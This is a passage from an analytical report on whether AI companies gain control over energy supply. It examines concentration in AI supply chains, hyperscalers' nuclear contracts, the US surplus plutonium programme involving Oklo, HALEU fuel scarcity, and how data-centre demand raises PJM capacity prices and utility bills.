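Akimitsu calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the main inputs to AI, using data from July 2026. Anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
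| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Most advanced chip-printing machines | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
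| Electricity | Not applicable | None |

Concentration is lowest in the markets where AI companies sell their own services and much higher among their suppliers. The scores for minerals are based on the shares of countries rather than firms, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. A country with many mining companies may still act as one seller when its government wants it to, as when China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

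The study covers electricity but does not score it. Akimitsu treats it as a shortage of grid connections rather than a market that a few firms have cornered. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years to connect, up from under two years in 2008, and about 2,600 GW of capacity is waiting in the queue. The danger for an AI company is being unable to get power. Higher electricity prices would do little to stop data centre construction, because chips and other hardware account for much more of the total cost.

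The study therefore can't show that AI companies dominate energy, and its figures for their own markets are rough. The figure for models comes from one service that passes users' requests to different AI systems, and the figure for cloud computing uses revenue in place of computing capacity.

By the same index, sellers are more concentrated than buyers in the US nuclear contracts listed earlier. Among the buyers, Google has 37 per cent of the contracted output, Meta 33 per cent, Amazon 23 per cent and Microsoft 7 per cent, for an index of about 3,000. Among the sellers, Constellation alone has 55 per cent, and the index is about 3,800. This is a small set of announced deals rather than a proper market, but it doesn't look like a few powerful buyers facing many weak sellers. Constellation is probably in a stronger position than any one of its customers.

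Constellation is also becoming a customer of Google. Under their deal, it will use Google's cloud services and AI agents to plan uprates and optimise the output of its plants. If Constellation came to rely on these tools, Google would have some influence over the operation of reactors it doesn't own. But a software supplier is usually easier to replace than a reactor, so Google would have less leverage over Constellation than Constellation has over Google's power supply.

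### Which kinds of control the companies have

Of the four kinds of control, the evidence is strongest for long-term contracts. Ownership is uncommon and mostly involves equipment that serves the companies' own data centres. This equipment gives them some independence from the grid but not control over other people's electricity.

Evidence that the companies have priority access is more mixed. FERC let Constellation move 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia to Crane, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). This should spare the reactor much of the usual wait for a full connection, which benefits Microsoft. But Constellation had those rights because it owned an old power plant, and another buyer could have benefited in the same way.

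The concern that AI companies could block other buyers is harder to dismiss. Meta has rights to the energy from up to six more TerraPower reactors by 2035, beyond the first two. TerraPower hopes to make as many as six reactors a year by the mid-2030s, so those additional reactors would amount to about one year's production. If TerraPower managed only eight reactors by 2035, Meta could claim the output of all of them, and other buyers, such as a steelworks or a city utility, would have to wait. But without Meta's support, TerraPower might build even fewer.

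That excuse does not apply to existing reactors. The contracts cover about 8.4 GW that was already running, or roughly 8 per cent of US nuclear capacity, and some last into the 2040s. Because of Amazon's contract at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland's only nuclear plant, a city utility that wanted a 20-year supply from the plant now has 500 MW less of its existing output to bid for, although nobody in the state will lose electricity as a result.

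## Whether weapons-grade plutonium and reactor fuel are passing to AI companies

An AI company that buys electricity from an existing reactor never possesses nuclear material, because the plant's operator buys the fuel, holds the licence for it and keeps the spent fuel. Companies developing new reactors are short of fuel. The US government has offered some of them plutonium from its weapons programme, and Meta is helping one of them pay for enriched uranium. None of these arrangements would give an AI company plutonium or enriched uranium, though Meta's money gives it an early claim on the electricity.

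### From burial to reactor fuel

The United States made roughly 100 tonnes of plutonium for weapons in the twentieth century and has declared about 61.5 tonnes of it surplus. It first planned to blend much of the surplus with uranium at a plant in South Carolina to make mixed oxide fuel (MOX) for power reactors. *U.S. Seeks to Give Weapons-Grade Plutonium to Start-Ups for Fuel* (Plumer, 2026) reports that the expected cost had passed $50 billion by 2018, when the first Trump administration cancelled the project. The Energy Department then planned to dilute 34 tonnes to make it unusable in weapons and bury it in New Mexico, at an estimated cost of $20 billion.

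In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to stop diluting plutonium and offer it to industry as fuel. The order made an exception for the department's legal obligations to South Carolina, which had won a promise in 2020 that 9.5 tonnes would leave the state by 2037.

The US Department of Energy called for applications on 21 October 2025 and gave companies a month to submit processing plans, funding commitments and a schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo selected for US surplus plutonium programme*. Nuclear News' *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* (2026) lists the 19.7 tonnes of surplus plutonium on offer as 4.4 tonnes of metal and 15.3 tonnes of oxide. On 26 May 2026, almost five months later than expected, the department chose Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. All five are nuclear companies,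 and none develops AI models or runs data centres for them.

The chosen companies gained only the right to negotiate. Talks began on 27 May, and the Department of Energy (2026) said on 22 June that they were ongoing. That seems to be the latest official account. As of early December, no company appears to have signed an agreement or received any plutonium.

Meanwhile, the department decided in March to restart HB-Line, a plutonium processing line at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In November it offered up to $50 million for eight research projects on fuels made from plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026).

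A lawsuit could slow the programme. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Public Interest Groups Warn NNSA on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) describes a letter of 8 September in which the South Carolina Environmental Law Project demanded a nationwide environmental review. The letter gave the department 30 days to reply before the Project's clients considered legal action. The threat is credible because an earlier suit by the same groups forced a nationwide review of plutonium core production for bombs.

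### Oklo's ties to Altman and Meta

The supposed link between the plutonium and AI is mostly Oklo, a Californian company developing a small fast reactor called the Aurora. Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*, correctly explains that Altman backed Oklo and formerly chaired it, but the title is wrong. Altman left the chair in April 2025, a month before the executive order. He is OpenAI's chief executive, but Oklo is a separate company, and his investment in it gives OpenAI no right to its fuel or electricity. Altman could profit personally if OpenAI became an Oklo customer, but that would be a conflict of interest inside OpenAI, not a transfer of plutonium to it.

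Meta has a more direct business relationship with Oklo. In January 2026 it agreed to pay in advance for electricity from a 1.2 GW group of Aurora reactors that Oklo plans to build in southern Ohio. Oklo intends to own and operate its reactors, so Meta would be a customer, as it is under its other nuclear contracts. A contract covers uranium fuel for the Ohio reactors, and Meta has no announced claim on the plutonium.

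Much of Oklo's need for fuel still comes from AI. In late 2025 Oklo told investors that its 14 GW of prospective orders came mainly from data centres and hyperscalers, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *Oklo Inc (OKLO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia is also working with Oklo and Los Alamos National Laboratory on AI models that could speed up nuclear fuel testing, but this research gives Nvidia no right to the material.

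### Who would hold and guard the plutonium

The Energy Department owns the plutonium now, and the companies still have to negotiate how they would take it over and secure it. They would pay to design, build, run and dismantle the processing facilities. They must also submit plans for packaging, transport, storage and security. Some of the plutonium may still be inside weapons, and the government would have to process and declassify it before handing it over.

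It is less clear who would check the companies' work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its strictest security rules, which require armed guards, to any licence holder with 2 kg or more of plutonium. But the Energy Department can authorise some facilities without a commission licence, and it describes the planned processing plants as "DOE-authorized". Oklo told investors that it could start in existing facilities and might need a commission licence to expand. If it does, the department promoting the programme would also supervise its first years. The department has promised "strict independent oversight", but did not name the overseer in its June statement.

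### Theft and the spread of weapons

Critics of the programme often conflate the risk of theft or proliferation, favouritism towards Oklo, and the leverage that fuel might give companies over the state. The objection about proliferation is the strongest and the least related to AI.

Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, says the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting enough material. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reports his comparison of plutonium with ordinary reactor fuel. That fuel is only about 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers want, so a thief would still need to enrich it. A chemist can separate plutonium from uranium without an enrichment plant, even after the two have been mixed into fuel, because they are different elements.

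Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to President Trump that 20 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for about 2,000 bombs (Markey, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency's threshold is 8 kg, the amount from which someone might make one bomb, so 19.7 tonnes would be enough for about 2,460.

A plant that handles plutonium as powder also has trouble accounting for all of it, because some sticks to equipment and every measurement has an error. A plant that processed 4 tonnes a year and could measure its stock to within 0.5 per cent would be unable to rule out the loss of 20 kg, enough for two bombs. By 1994 a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 70 kg, much of it dust inside the equipment.

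Markey's other argument does not depend on theft. Since the 1970s the United States has avoided plutonium fuel at home and discouraged it abroad, partly so that countries with nuclear power would not learn to extract plutonium from used fuel. Markey argues that the United States cannot go on discouraging others if it uses plutonium itself. The effect is hard to measure. France and Japan went ahead with plutonium fuel despite the American example. But South Korea, for example, has long sought American consent to reprocess its fuel, and it would have a better case if the United States used plutonium fuel too.

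Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is worried mainly about the regulator. He told the Financial Times that the plan would be less of a concern "if there were adults in the room" and the government could be trusted to set the right standards. Ernest Moniz, energy secretary under President Obama, similarly warned that weakening the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence could lead to hasty deployment of reactors with safety and security flaws (Clarke 2026, *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*).

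Oklo and its European partner Newcleo reply that a reactor destroys plutonium by splitting it, which they call "disposition through use". They have a point, because half of any buried plutonium-239 would still be there after 24,000 years. But no reactor now operating in the United States was designed for plutonium fuel. For years the practical choice will be between leaving the plutonium in guarded storage and moving it through new factories to reactors that may be finished late. Burial also requires handling and transport, but none once the plutonium is in the ground.

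The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, supports ending dilution. It argues that making some of the plutonium available could make material for reactor fuel cheaper and less scarce. Roecker answers that other countries have tried this and concluded that plutonium was a liability. Newcleo's chief executive, Stefano Buono, blames the failure of the South Carolina plant on government management and a lack of customers, and says Newcleo could make the fuel at a competitive cost.

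Markey cites government estimates of $49 billion for turning the surplus into fuel and $20 billion for burying it. Those figures make Buono's claim hard to believe, but they are for a government project. Under the new programme, the companies are supposed to pay for the processing plants, so the estimates do not show what it would cost taxpayers. The public would still pay if the companies ran out of money.

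### Whether the department favoured Oklo

Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until his confirmation in February 2025. Markey (2025) adds that Wright and his wife gave about $458,000 to Trump's campaign and $330,400 to the Republican National Committee in 2024. Oklo spent 500 per cent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Wright sold his Oklo shares and publicly promised to "not participate personally and substantially" in decisions about the company.

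In late 2025 Sherwood News quoted a Financial Times report that Wright's department had chosen Oklo for programmes to speed up reactors and fuel plants. The report also cited Bank of America's view that the relationship had helped give Oklo an edge over its rivals. This shows that investors value the connection, but it does not show that Wright intervened.

However, the department granted Oklo access to recovered reactor fuel in early 2020, after a competition that began in 2019, long before Wright took office. It also chose four other companies for the plutonium talks. There is a clear appearance of a conflict of interest, but no public proof that it changed the result. The applications, the department's scores and its correspondence with Oklo would be better evidence of whether it did. The final division of the plutonium may also help, since suspicion of favoritism would grow if Oklo received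 most of it on easier terms than the others.

Selection can benefit a company even if no plutonium is ever transferred. Oklo's share price rose by more than 4 per cent on the day of the announcement, and the department expects the programme to help companies raise private money. Favouritism is therefore a reasonable worry now, while the programme adds a risk of theft only once the plutonium leaves its current storage.

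### Why HALEU is scarce

Oklo describes plutonium as a "bridge fuel" to use until the supply of HALEU, the more highly enriched uranium that several new reactor designs need, grows. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. To make 1 kg of HALEU enriched to just under 20 per cent, a plant needs about 42 kg of natural uranium and roughly five times the enrichment work that 1 kg of ordinary fuel takes. (This assumes that it leaves 0.25 per cent uranium-235 in its waste.)

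The physics of making HALEU is well understood, but few companies built plants for it because for years hardly anyone ordered it. Enrichment companies wanted firm orders before they invested, but reactor developers could not promise to buy fuel because banks would not finance their reactors without a fuel supply. Russia was the only commercial supplier. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with waivers possible until 2028.

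Centrus Energy makes HALEU at a plant in Piketon, Ohio, where its demonstration line has produced about 900 kg a year. The Department of Energy has set aside about 5 tonnes of HALEU, recovered from the fuel of an old experimental reactor, for Oklo's first Aurora in Idaho. That is more than five years of output from Centrus's line. In January 2026 the department awarded $900 million each to Centrus and General Matter, a newer company, to build more HALEU capacity. Urenco, a European enrichment company, plans a HALEU plant in Britain.

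Oklo wants the plutonium because the Centrus line produces HALEU so slowly. It told investors that fuel with about 11 per cent plutonium works as well as HALEU enriched to 19 per cent. At that concentration, 19.7 tonnes of plutonium would make about 179 tonnes of fuel, as much as the Centrus line could produce in 200 years. But Oklo would have to share the plutonium with the other four companies, and someone would first have to build a plant to make the fuel.

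### What Meta's advance payment secures

On 12 November 2026 Oklo and Centrus signed several contracts for HALEU, with deliveries to begin in 2029. According to Oklo (2026), the contracts cover enough fuel for up to five Aurora reactors for several years. Five reactors at the planned 75 MW each would supply 375 MW, less than a third of the Ohio project's 1.2 GW. Some of the fuel may go to other sites, including the Idaho reactor for later refuelling.

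Meta pays Oklo in advance for electricity, and Oklo pays Centrus in advance for fuel, which helps Centrus build new centrifuges. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) reports that Centrus now has $5.4 billion in contracts and commitments for the ordinary enriched uranium and HALEU that the expansion is meant to produce.

The deal makes it more likely that Meta's electricity will arrive on time, while Oklo gets the fuel and needs a licence to hold it. Meta has not bought a share of Centrus's output through this deal and cannot direct uranium to another reactor. It probably does have influence over Oklo, because the January agreement tied Meta's payments to progress on the project. Oklo has promised money to Centrus and would find it hard to refuse a request from Meta, which supplies that money.

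### Whether early buyers can shut others out

Suppose Centrus's expansion can make 10 tonnes of HALEU a year and early buyers reserve 8. A company that arrives later can compete for only 2 tonnes. But if the early buyers' payments made the expansion possible, the latecomer is still better off than it would be with only the demonstration line, which makes 0.9 tonnes for everyone.

The arrangement would do more harm if a buyer reserved fuel it could not use. Oklo has not yet operated a commercial reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected its first licence application in 2022 because it lacked information. If the fuel arrives in 2029 and the reactors are not ready, Oklo might store it while another developer with a working design waits. A clause releasing unused fuel to other buyers would help, but neither company mentioned one when announcing the deal.

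Oklo may also become a supplier to its competitors. AllMind's *Q2 2026 Oklo Inc Earnings Call* (2026) records Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, saying in August that the company's fuel plants could supply "potentially other nuclear fuel customers" as well as its own reactors. A reactor developer that bought fuel from Oklo would depend on a rival with reason to serve itself first. This is a plausible problem for the 2030s, but Oklo is not yet in that position, and would reach it only if Centrus, General Matter, Urenco and the government all failed to offer an alternative.

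The government has some control over who gets reactor fuel. It can allocate high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) from its own stocks and attach conditions to the money it gives enrichment companies. It also wants to group several stages of the fuel cycle on "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include enrichment, fuel recycling, reactors and data centres. *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy has chosen those three states to start drafting host agreements. Being on such a campus would not give an AI company any right to the nuclear fuel there. The states could also require that reactors on the campus serve the public grid and that other developers get fair access to the fuel plants.

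### Leverage over the state

The government currently has most of the leverage over the plutonium. It owns the whole stock, and the five companies that want some can't buy weapons-grade plutonium elsewhere. The government can refuse to sign, or offer a larger share to whichever company accepts stricter terms.

The executive order weakened that position by stopping dilution before anyone had agreed to take the plutonium. In the bargaining model above, the government gave up one of its outside options. At the old estimate of $20 billion for 34 tonnes, burying 19.7 tonnes would cost about $11.6 billion, which the government could have compared with any company's offer. Now it has to reach a deal, store the plutonium indefinitely or reverse its policy. The administration also wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050, so it may be reluctant to let the talks fail. Continued storage is still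 a real alternative, though, because the plutonium is already under guard.

The stock is also too small to give its holders lasting power over electricity supply. If reactors split every atom of the 19.7 tonnes and turned 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, they would produce about 180 TWh, roughly what US data centres used in 2023. Fast reactors could get more energy from the uranium mixed with the plutonium, but that would take many years, and Oklo has not yet completed its first reactor.

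A company could gain more leverage if it got into financial trouble after receiving the plutonium. The government could not let a bankrupt start-up stop paying its guards. It would have to take the material back or keep the company going, and the owners could ask for help on terms that favored them. Something similar happened at West Valley, New York, where a private company stopped reprocessing used fuel in 1972 and later left the site to New York State. Taxpayers have since spent billions of dollars on the clean-up.

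The department's rule that companies must pay for decommissioning does not solve this problem, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. A bond or trust fund, paid in full before any plutonium moved, would give better protection. Without one, a start-up in financial trouble might ask its richest customer for a rescue. In Oklo's case that could be Meta, which could demand a share of the company or a say in its plans in return. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have to approve any transfer of control over a reactor or fuel plant that it licenses. The Energy Department would need to write an equivalent right to refuse a transfer into the contract for any plant that it alone had authorised.

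## Whether data centres raise other customers' costs or crowd them out

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills by pushing up prices in a shared wholesale market, or when a utility charges those customers for equipment it builds to serve the data centres. They can also lower bills by helping to pay for wires and plants that the utility would have needed anyway. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much spare capacity the grid has, and PJM now has very little.

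### How new demand raises the price for everyone

PJM's capacity auction has a uniform price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, then pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive offer it accepted.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity, and the highest bid it has to accept from a plant owner is $50 a unit. Every owner receives that price, so customers pay $5,000. A data centre then adds 5 units of demand, and meeting it means accepting bids of up to $80. Every owner now receives $80 a unit. The data centre pays $400 for its 5 units, while existing customers pay $8,000 for the same 100 units that used to cost them $5,000.

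In this example, the data centre pays $80 a unit like everyone else, but little of the extra money pays for new supply. If the 5 extra units cost $65 each to provide, that accounts for $325 of the $3,400 increase. The other $3,075 is profit for plant owners, and nearly all of it goes to plants that were already running.

Defenders of a uniform price usually argue that it gives owners little reason to exaggerate their costs, and that a high price attracts new plants, which bring the price down again. But Akimitsu found that a new plant waits about five years to connect, so the price can take a long time to fall. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are holding back because nobody knows how much data centres will grow and PJM keeps considering changes to its rules.

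Any new demand has this effect, including demand from a car factory or a town full of heat pumps. The owner of an office block built in 1990 has no obvious right to cheaper capacity than the owner of a data centre built in 2026, so the price rise isn't unfair just because new demand caused it. The complaint is stronger when the data centre may never be built. If it isn't built in the example, the region has still bought 105 units, and existing customers pay the full $8,400 unless PJM can resell the surplus.

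### The market monitor's estimate of $29.4 billion

Capacity in PJM cost $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024. It cost more than nine times as much the following year and has stayed high. PJM charges each electricity supplier according to its customers' share of demand in the five busiest summer hours. A household that draws 3 kilowatts in those hours would account for about $32 a year at the 2024 price and $356 at the latest one. Not every household has seen such a rise, partly because some regulated utilities own plants that earn the higher price, and that income can offset what their customers pay.

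Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse, has estimated how much of the cost is due to data centres:

| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
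| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Total | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion |

Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, gave the latest figures to the trade publication Utility Dive after the July 2026 auction. Data centres account for 46 per cent of the four-year total. Their share is about $445 for each of the 66 million people in PJM's region, though businesses pay much of it directly.

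The monitor estimates data centres' effect on costs by rerunning each auction with the same offers from power plants but without data centres in the demand forecast. It attributes the difference between the two bills to data centres. The rerun excludes both existing data centres and those that utilities expect, and the expected ones account for most of the difference. The first three auctions account for $23.1 billion of the total, and Utility Dive reported in January that $21.3 billion of that came from forecast growth beyond existing data centres. In the auction for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for data centres not yet built.

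The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) summarises the same research as finding that speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61 per cent, while existing and committed data centres raised them by only 4 per cent. The association represents factories that pay these bills. Its headline figure of $47 billion is wrong because it is the cost of all the capacity in three auctions, more than twice what the monitor attributed to forecasts.

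The monitor's figures somewhat overstate what other customers lost, because they include what data centres themselves pay, like the $400 in the example. They also assume that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centres. With less demand and lower prices, some owners would probably have closed their plants, which would have pushed the price back up a little.

The price cap biases the estimate in the opposite direction. After an agreement with Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, PJM set a ceiling and a floor on the price in two auctions, and later extended these limits to the next two. According to Power Magazine, PJM's simulation shows that without the cap, the July auction price would have reached $554.72 across the region and the auction would have cost about $29.7 billion. The cap limits how far the real price can rise above the monitor's hypothetical price.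 This is probably why the share attributed to data centres has fallen from almost two thirds to 38 per cent, even though their demand has grown.

The cap therefore saved customers about $13.3 billion in a single auction, at the plant owners' expense. That is more than twice what the monitor attributed to data centres. The saving depended on the extension, because Shapiro's original agreement did not cover the July auction. That agreement had already saved customers $3.2 billion in the auction for 2026/27, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive, so a governor did benefit the public by bargaining with the grid operator. But a capped price also gives investors less reason to build the plants that would end the shortage.

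### The argument that PJM is to blame

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to companies and investors in the chip and data centre industry, puts most of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), its analysts describe spending six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy.

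Boswall and colleagues conclude that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing power plants by about 3.8 GW. They argue that PJM's model gives too little credit for the extra power gas turbines produce in winter, when the air is denser, and for the protection against freezing that owners have added since a storm in December 2022 knocked out many plants. Correcting this would have saved $6.7 billion in the auction for 2025/26 and $4.9 billion in the next one.

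The saving for 2025/26 would have come with only 14 MW less capacity, about the output of a few wind turbines. When supply is this tight, a small change in the quantity available can change the price dramatically.

Boswall and colleagues also criticise the auction's design. PJM contracts for one year at a time, often with too little notice for anyone to build a plant, and it pays old plants the same price as new ones. They say every other capacity market in the world distinguishes between the two. In the example above, a separate auction for the 5 new units would have cost $400 and left the other 100 at $50, so the existing customers would have lost nothing.

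The firm has a commercial interest in data centres, and its clients would prefer the public to blame PJM. But Greene and Willey (2026) of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, also argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that PJM relies too much on short-term prices.

The two explanations are compatible, because a price increase can have several causes that are each necessary. Suppose the price stays at $50 as long as a region has at least 5 spare units and jumps to $80 when it has none. The region starts with 10 spare units, a data centre uses 5, and a faulty model overlooks the other 5, so the price rises to $80. Removing either the data centre or the error would have kept the price at $50. A monitor could therefore correctly attribute the whole increase to the data centre, and a critic could correctly attribute it to the model. For the same reason, SemiAnalysis's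 $12 billion should not be added to the monitor's $29.4 billion.

Bowring also wants to change the auction. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026) would have data centres bring their own new generation or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction, and PJM would run the main auction without them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged in March to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres, but Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot do this under PJM's current rules. Bowring and the analysts who blame PJM support a similar remedy, though they disagree about the cause.

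### The emergency purchase that shrank

High prices have not brought PJM enough capacity. For 2027/28 it secured a reserve of 14.4 per cent. Its target was 20 per cent, the level at which it expects a shortage about once in ten years. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to a surge in data centre demand and delays in global supply chains.

The White House asked PJM to hold a special "backstop" auction by September 2026. PJM chose March 2027 instead, and the members of FERC criticised the delay, as Energy Central reported in April. PJM then brought the date forward. It planned to buy about 6,800 MW under contracts that would run to 2043 and pay plants to be available even if the data centres never opened.

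PJM has no money of its own, so somebody else would have to pay for the plants. A supermajority of PJM's members backed one plan, but the board rejected it because it "would not provide sufficient assurance" that anyone would buy enough capacity, according to the National Law Review. The board's own plan offered more certainty about the plants than about who would pay for them. If states made no rules for charging data centres, the board admitted, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned" (Utility Dive).

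PJM could not settle the matter itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand*, because it can divide costs among utilities and other suppliers, but state law governs how those suppliers charge their customers. Boswall and colleagues wrote in August that no state in the region had yet adopted the necessary rules. Maryland's consumer advocate, who represents households in electricity rate disputes, warned that PJM's plan could expose customers to up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

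FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction just before it was due to open on 30 September (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). A week later the Department of Energy urged PJM to track whether each data centre project opened, shrank or collapsed, so that PJM could charge the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

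*PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities then lowered their forecasts of large loads, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated PJM might have to buy as little as 630 MW. If PJM had already bought 6,800 MW, the extra 6,170 MW would have cost about $732 million a year at the latest auction price, or $11 billion over 15 years. Developers of new plants would probably have asked for a higher price. Some of that capacity would eventually have been used, since PJM expects demand from large new customers to grow by about 70 GW by 2038, but customers would have paid for it long before they needed it.

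It isn't clear why the utilities cut their forecasts by so much. Developers may have cancelled projects, or the utilities may have become more careful once they faced paying for unused capacity. PJM's forecast depends on what utilities report, and if one utility exaggerates, the rest of the region can end up sharing the cost. PJM's executives had warned for some time that these forecasts were inflated, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*.

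PJM had already cut its forecast for the summer of 2028 by 4.4 GW in January, partly because it vetted planned data centres more strictly. In the same report, it raised its long-term forecast to a peak demand of about 222 GW by 2036 (Utility Dive). That growth may well be real, but customers lose money when PJM buys capacity for years in which the data centres have not yet arrived.

### The attempt to delay the December auction

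The smaller forecasts came too late for the next regular auction, which was due to open on 9 December 2026 and covers the year starting in June 2029. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction until data centres were removed from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor estimated that holding it as planned would add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs linked to data centres.

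PJM's board refused on 25 November. Two days later, the advocates for Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois filed a complaint with FERC. Liu (2026) sets out both sides' arguments in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*. PJM says that every forecast is uncertain, a late change would disrupt the market, and the price cap already protects customers. The advocates reply that the cap limits the price of each megawatt but not how many megawatts PJM buys.

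The advocates have a good point about how much capacity PJM buys. At the cap of $337.83 per megawatt-day, every 1,000 MW bought for data centres that do not open would cost other customers about $123 million a year. PJM's concern about disruption is also partly valid, because investors in new plants need to know that auctions will take place on time. But PJM had planned to leave new data centre demand out of this auction, and dropped the idea only after FERC rejected a related proposal in October.

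As of 4 December FERC had not ruled on the complaint. It had set 17 December as the deadline for responses, two days after bidding was due to close, so the auction would go ahead unless FERC acted sooner. Refunds would be hard to get because courts and FERC have been reluctant to reopen auctions once the results are known. FERC has paused the backstop purchase until next spring.

The advocates also have limited influence over PJM's rules. In September, PJM's members approved a governance reform proposed by a group of members and rejected one proposed by the consumer advocates. State representatives called the winning proposal unsatisfactory, as Altenburg (2026) reports in *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*. The members include plant owners and utilities, some of which gain from high capacity prices. Most of the resistance to protecting ratepayers here came from inside the electricity industry,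 although AI companies caused much of the demand.

### Utility rates and confidential contracts

Costs can also shift between customers of a single utility. When a state commission sets rates, it first decides how much the utility may collect in total, then divides that amount among households, businesses and industry. If a data centre pays less than the utility spends to serve it, the other customers make up the difference.

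Suppose a utility builds lines and a substation for a data centre that cost $10 million a year, but charges the data centre only $7 million. If the other $3 million is spread across 300,000 other customers, each pays an extra $10 a year. Few people would notice that on a bill, and challenging it would cost any one of them far more than $10.

In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe (2025) argue that utilities have a motive to offer data centres discounts, because the return utilities earn on new equipment can still make the deal worthwhile. Households cannot switch to another utility's wires, so they are the easiest customers to charge for the costs that data centres don't cover.

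Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases and found that utilities often serve data centres under special contracts whose terms are not public. Commissions tend to approve these contracts with little analysis of whether other customers will end up paying. The study shows that utilities have the motive and the opportunity to shift costs to other customers. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot check whether utilities have done so, and the study does not give a reliable total for the costs shifted.

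Transmission costs are easier to trace because some of the spending is public. Grid operators spread the cost of many lines over a wide area under rules that FERC approves, and state commissions have little choice but to pass it on to customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in 2025 that customers in seven PJM states would pay more than $4 billion for data centre connections that utilities had planned in 2024. In July 2026, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC, in an order on large loads, still had not specified who should pay for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

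### When more demand lowers rates

The argument that data centres lower rates relies on the fact that most of a utility's costs are fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and wires and sells 10 million MWh, so its fixed costs are $100 per MWh. If a data centre buys another 2 million MWh and the utility needs no new equipment, fixed costs fall to about $83 per MWh, and everyone could pay less. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year to serve the data centre, fixed costs rise to about $108 per MWh.

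The break-even point is $200 million, the data centre's 2 million MWh multiplied by the old cost of $100 per MWh. In general, a new customer lowers the average rate if serving it costs less per MWh than the utility already charges, and raises it if serving it costs more. The cost is usually lower when the utility's lines have plenty of spare capacity. It is often higher when the utility needs a new power plant, because a plant built today costs much more than one that customers paid off years ago.

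Several studies have found that demand growth lowered rates. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues (2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024. Prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, and an extra 10 per cent of demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The study is good evidence for those years, but many grids still had spare capacity then, and it ends before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025.

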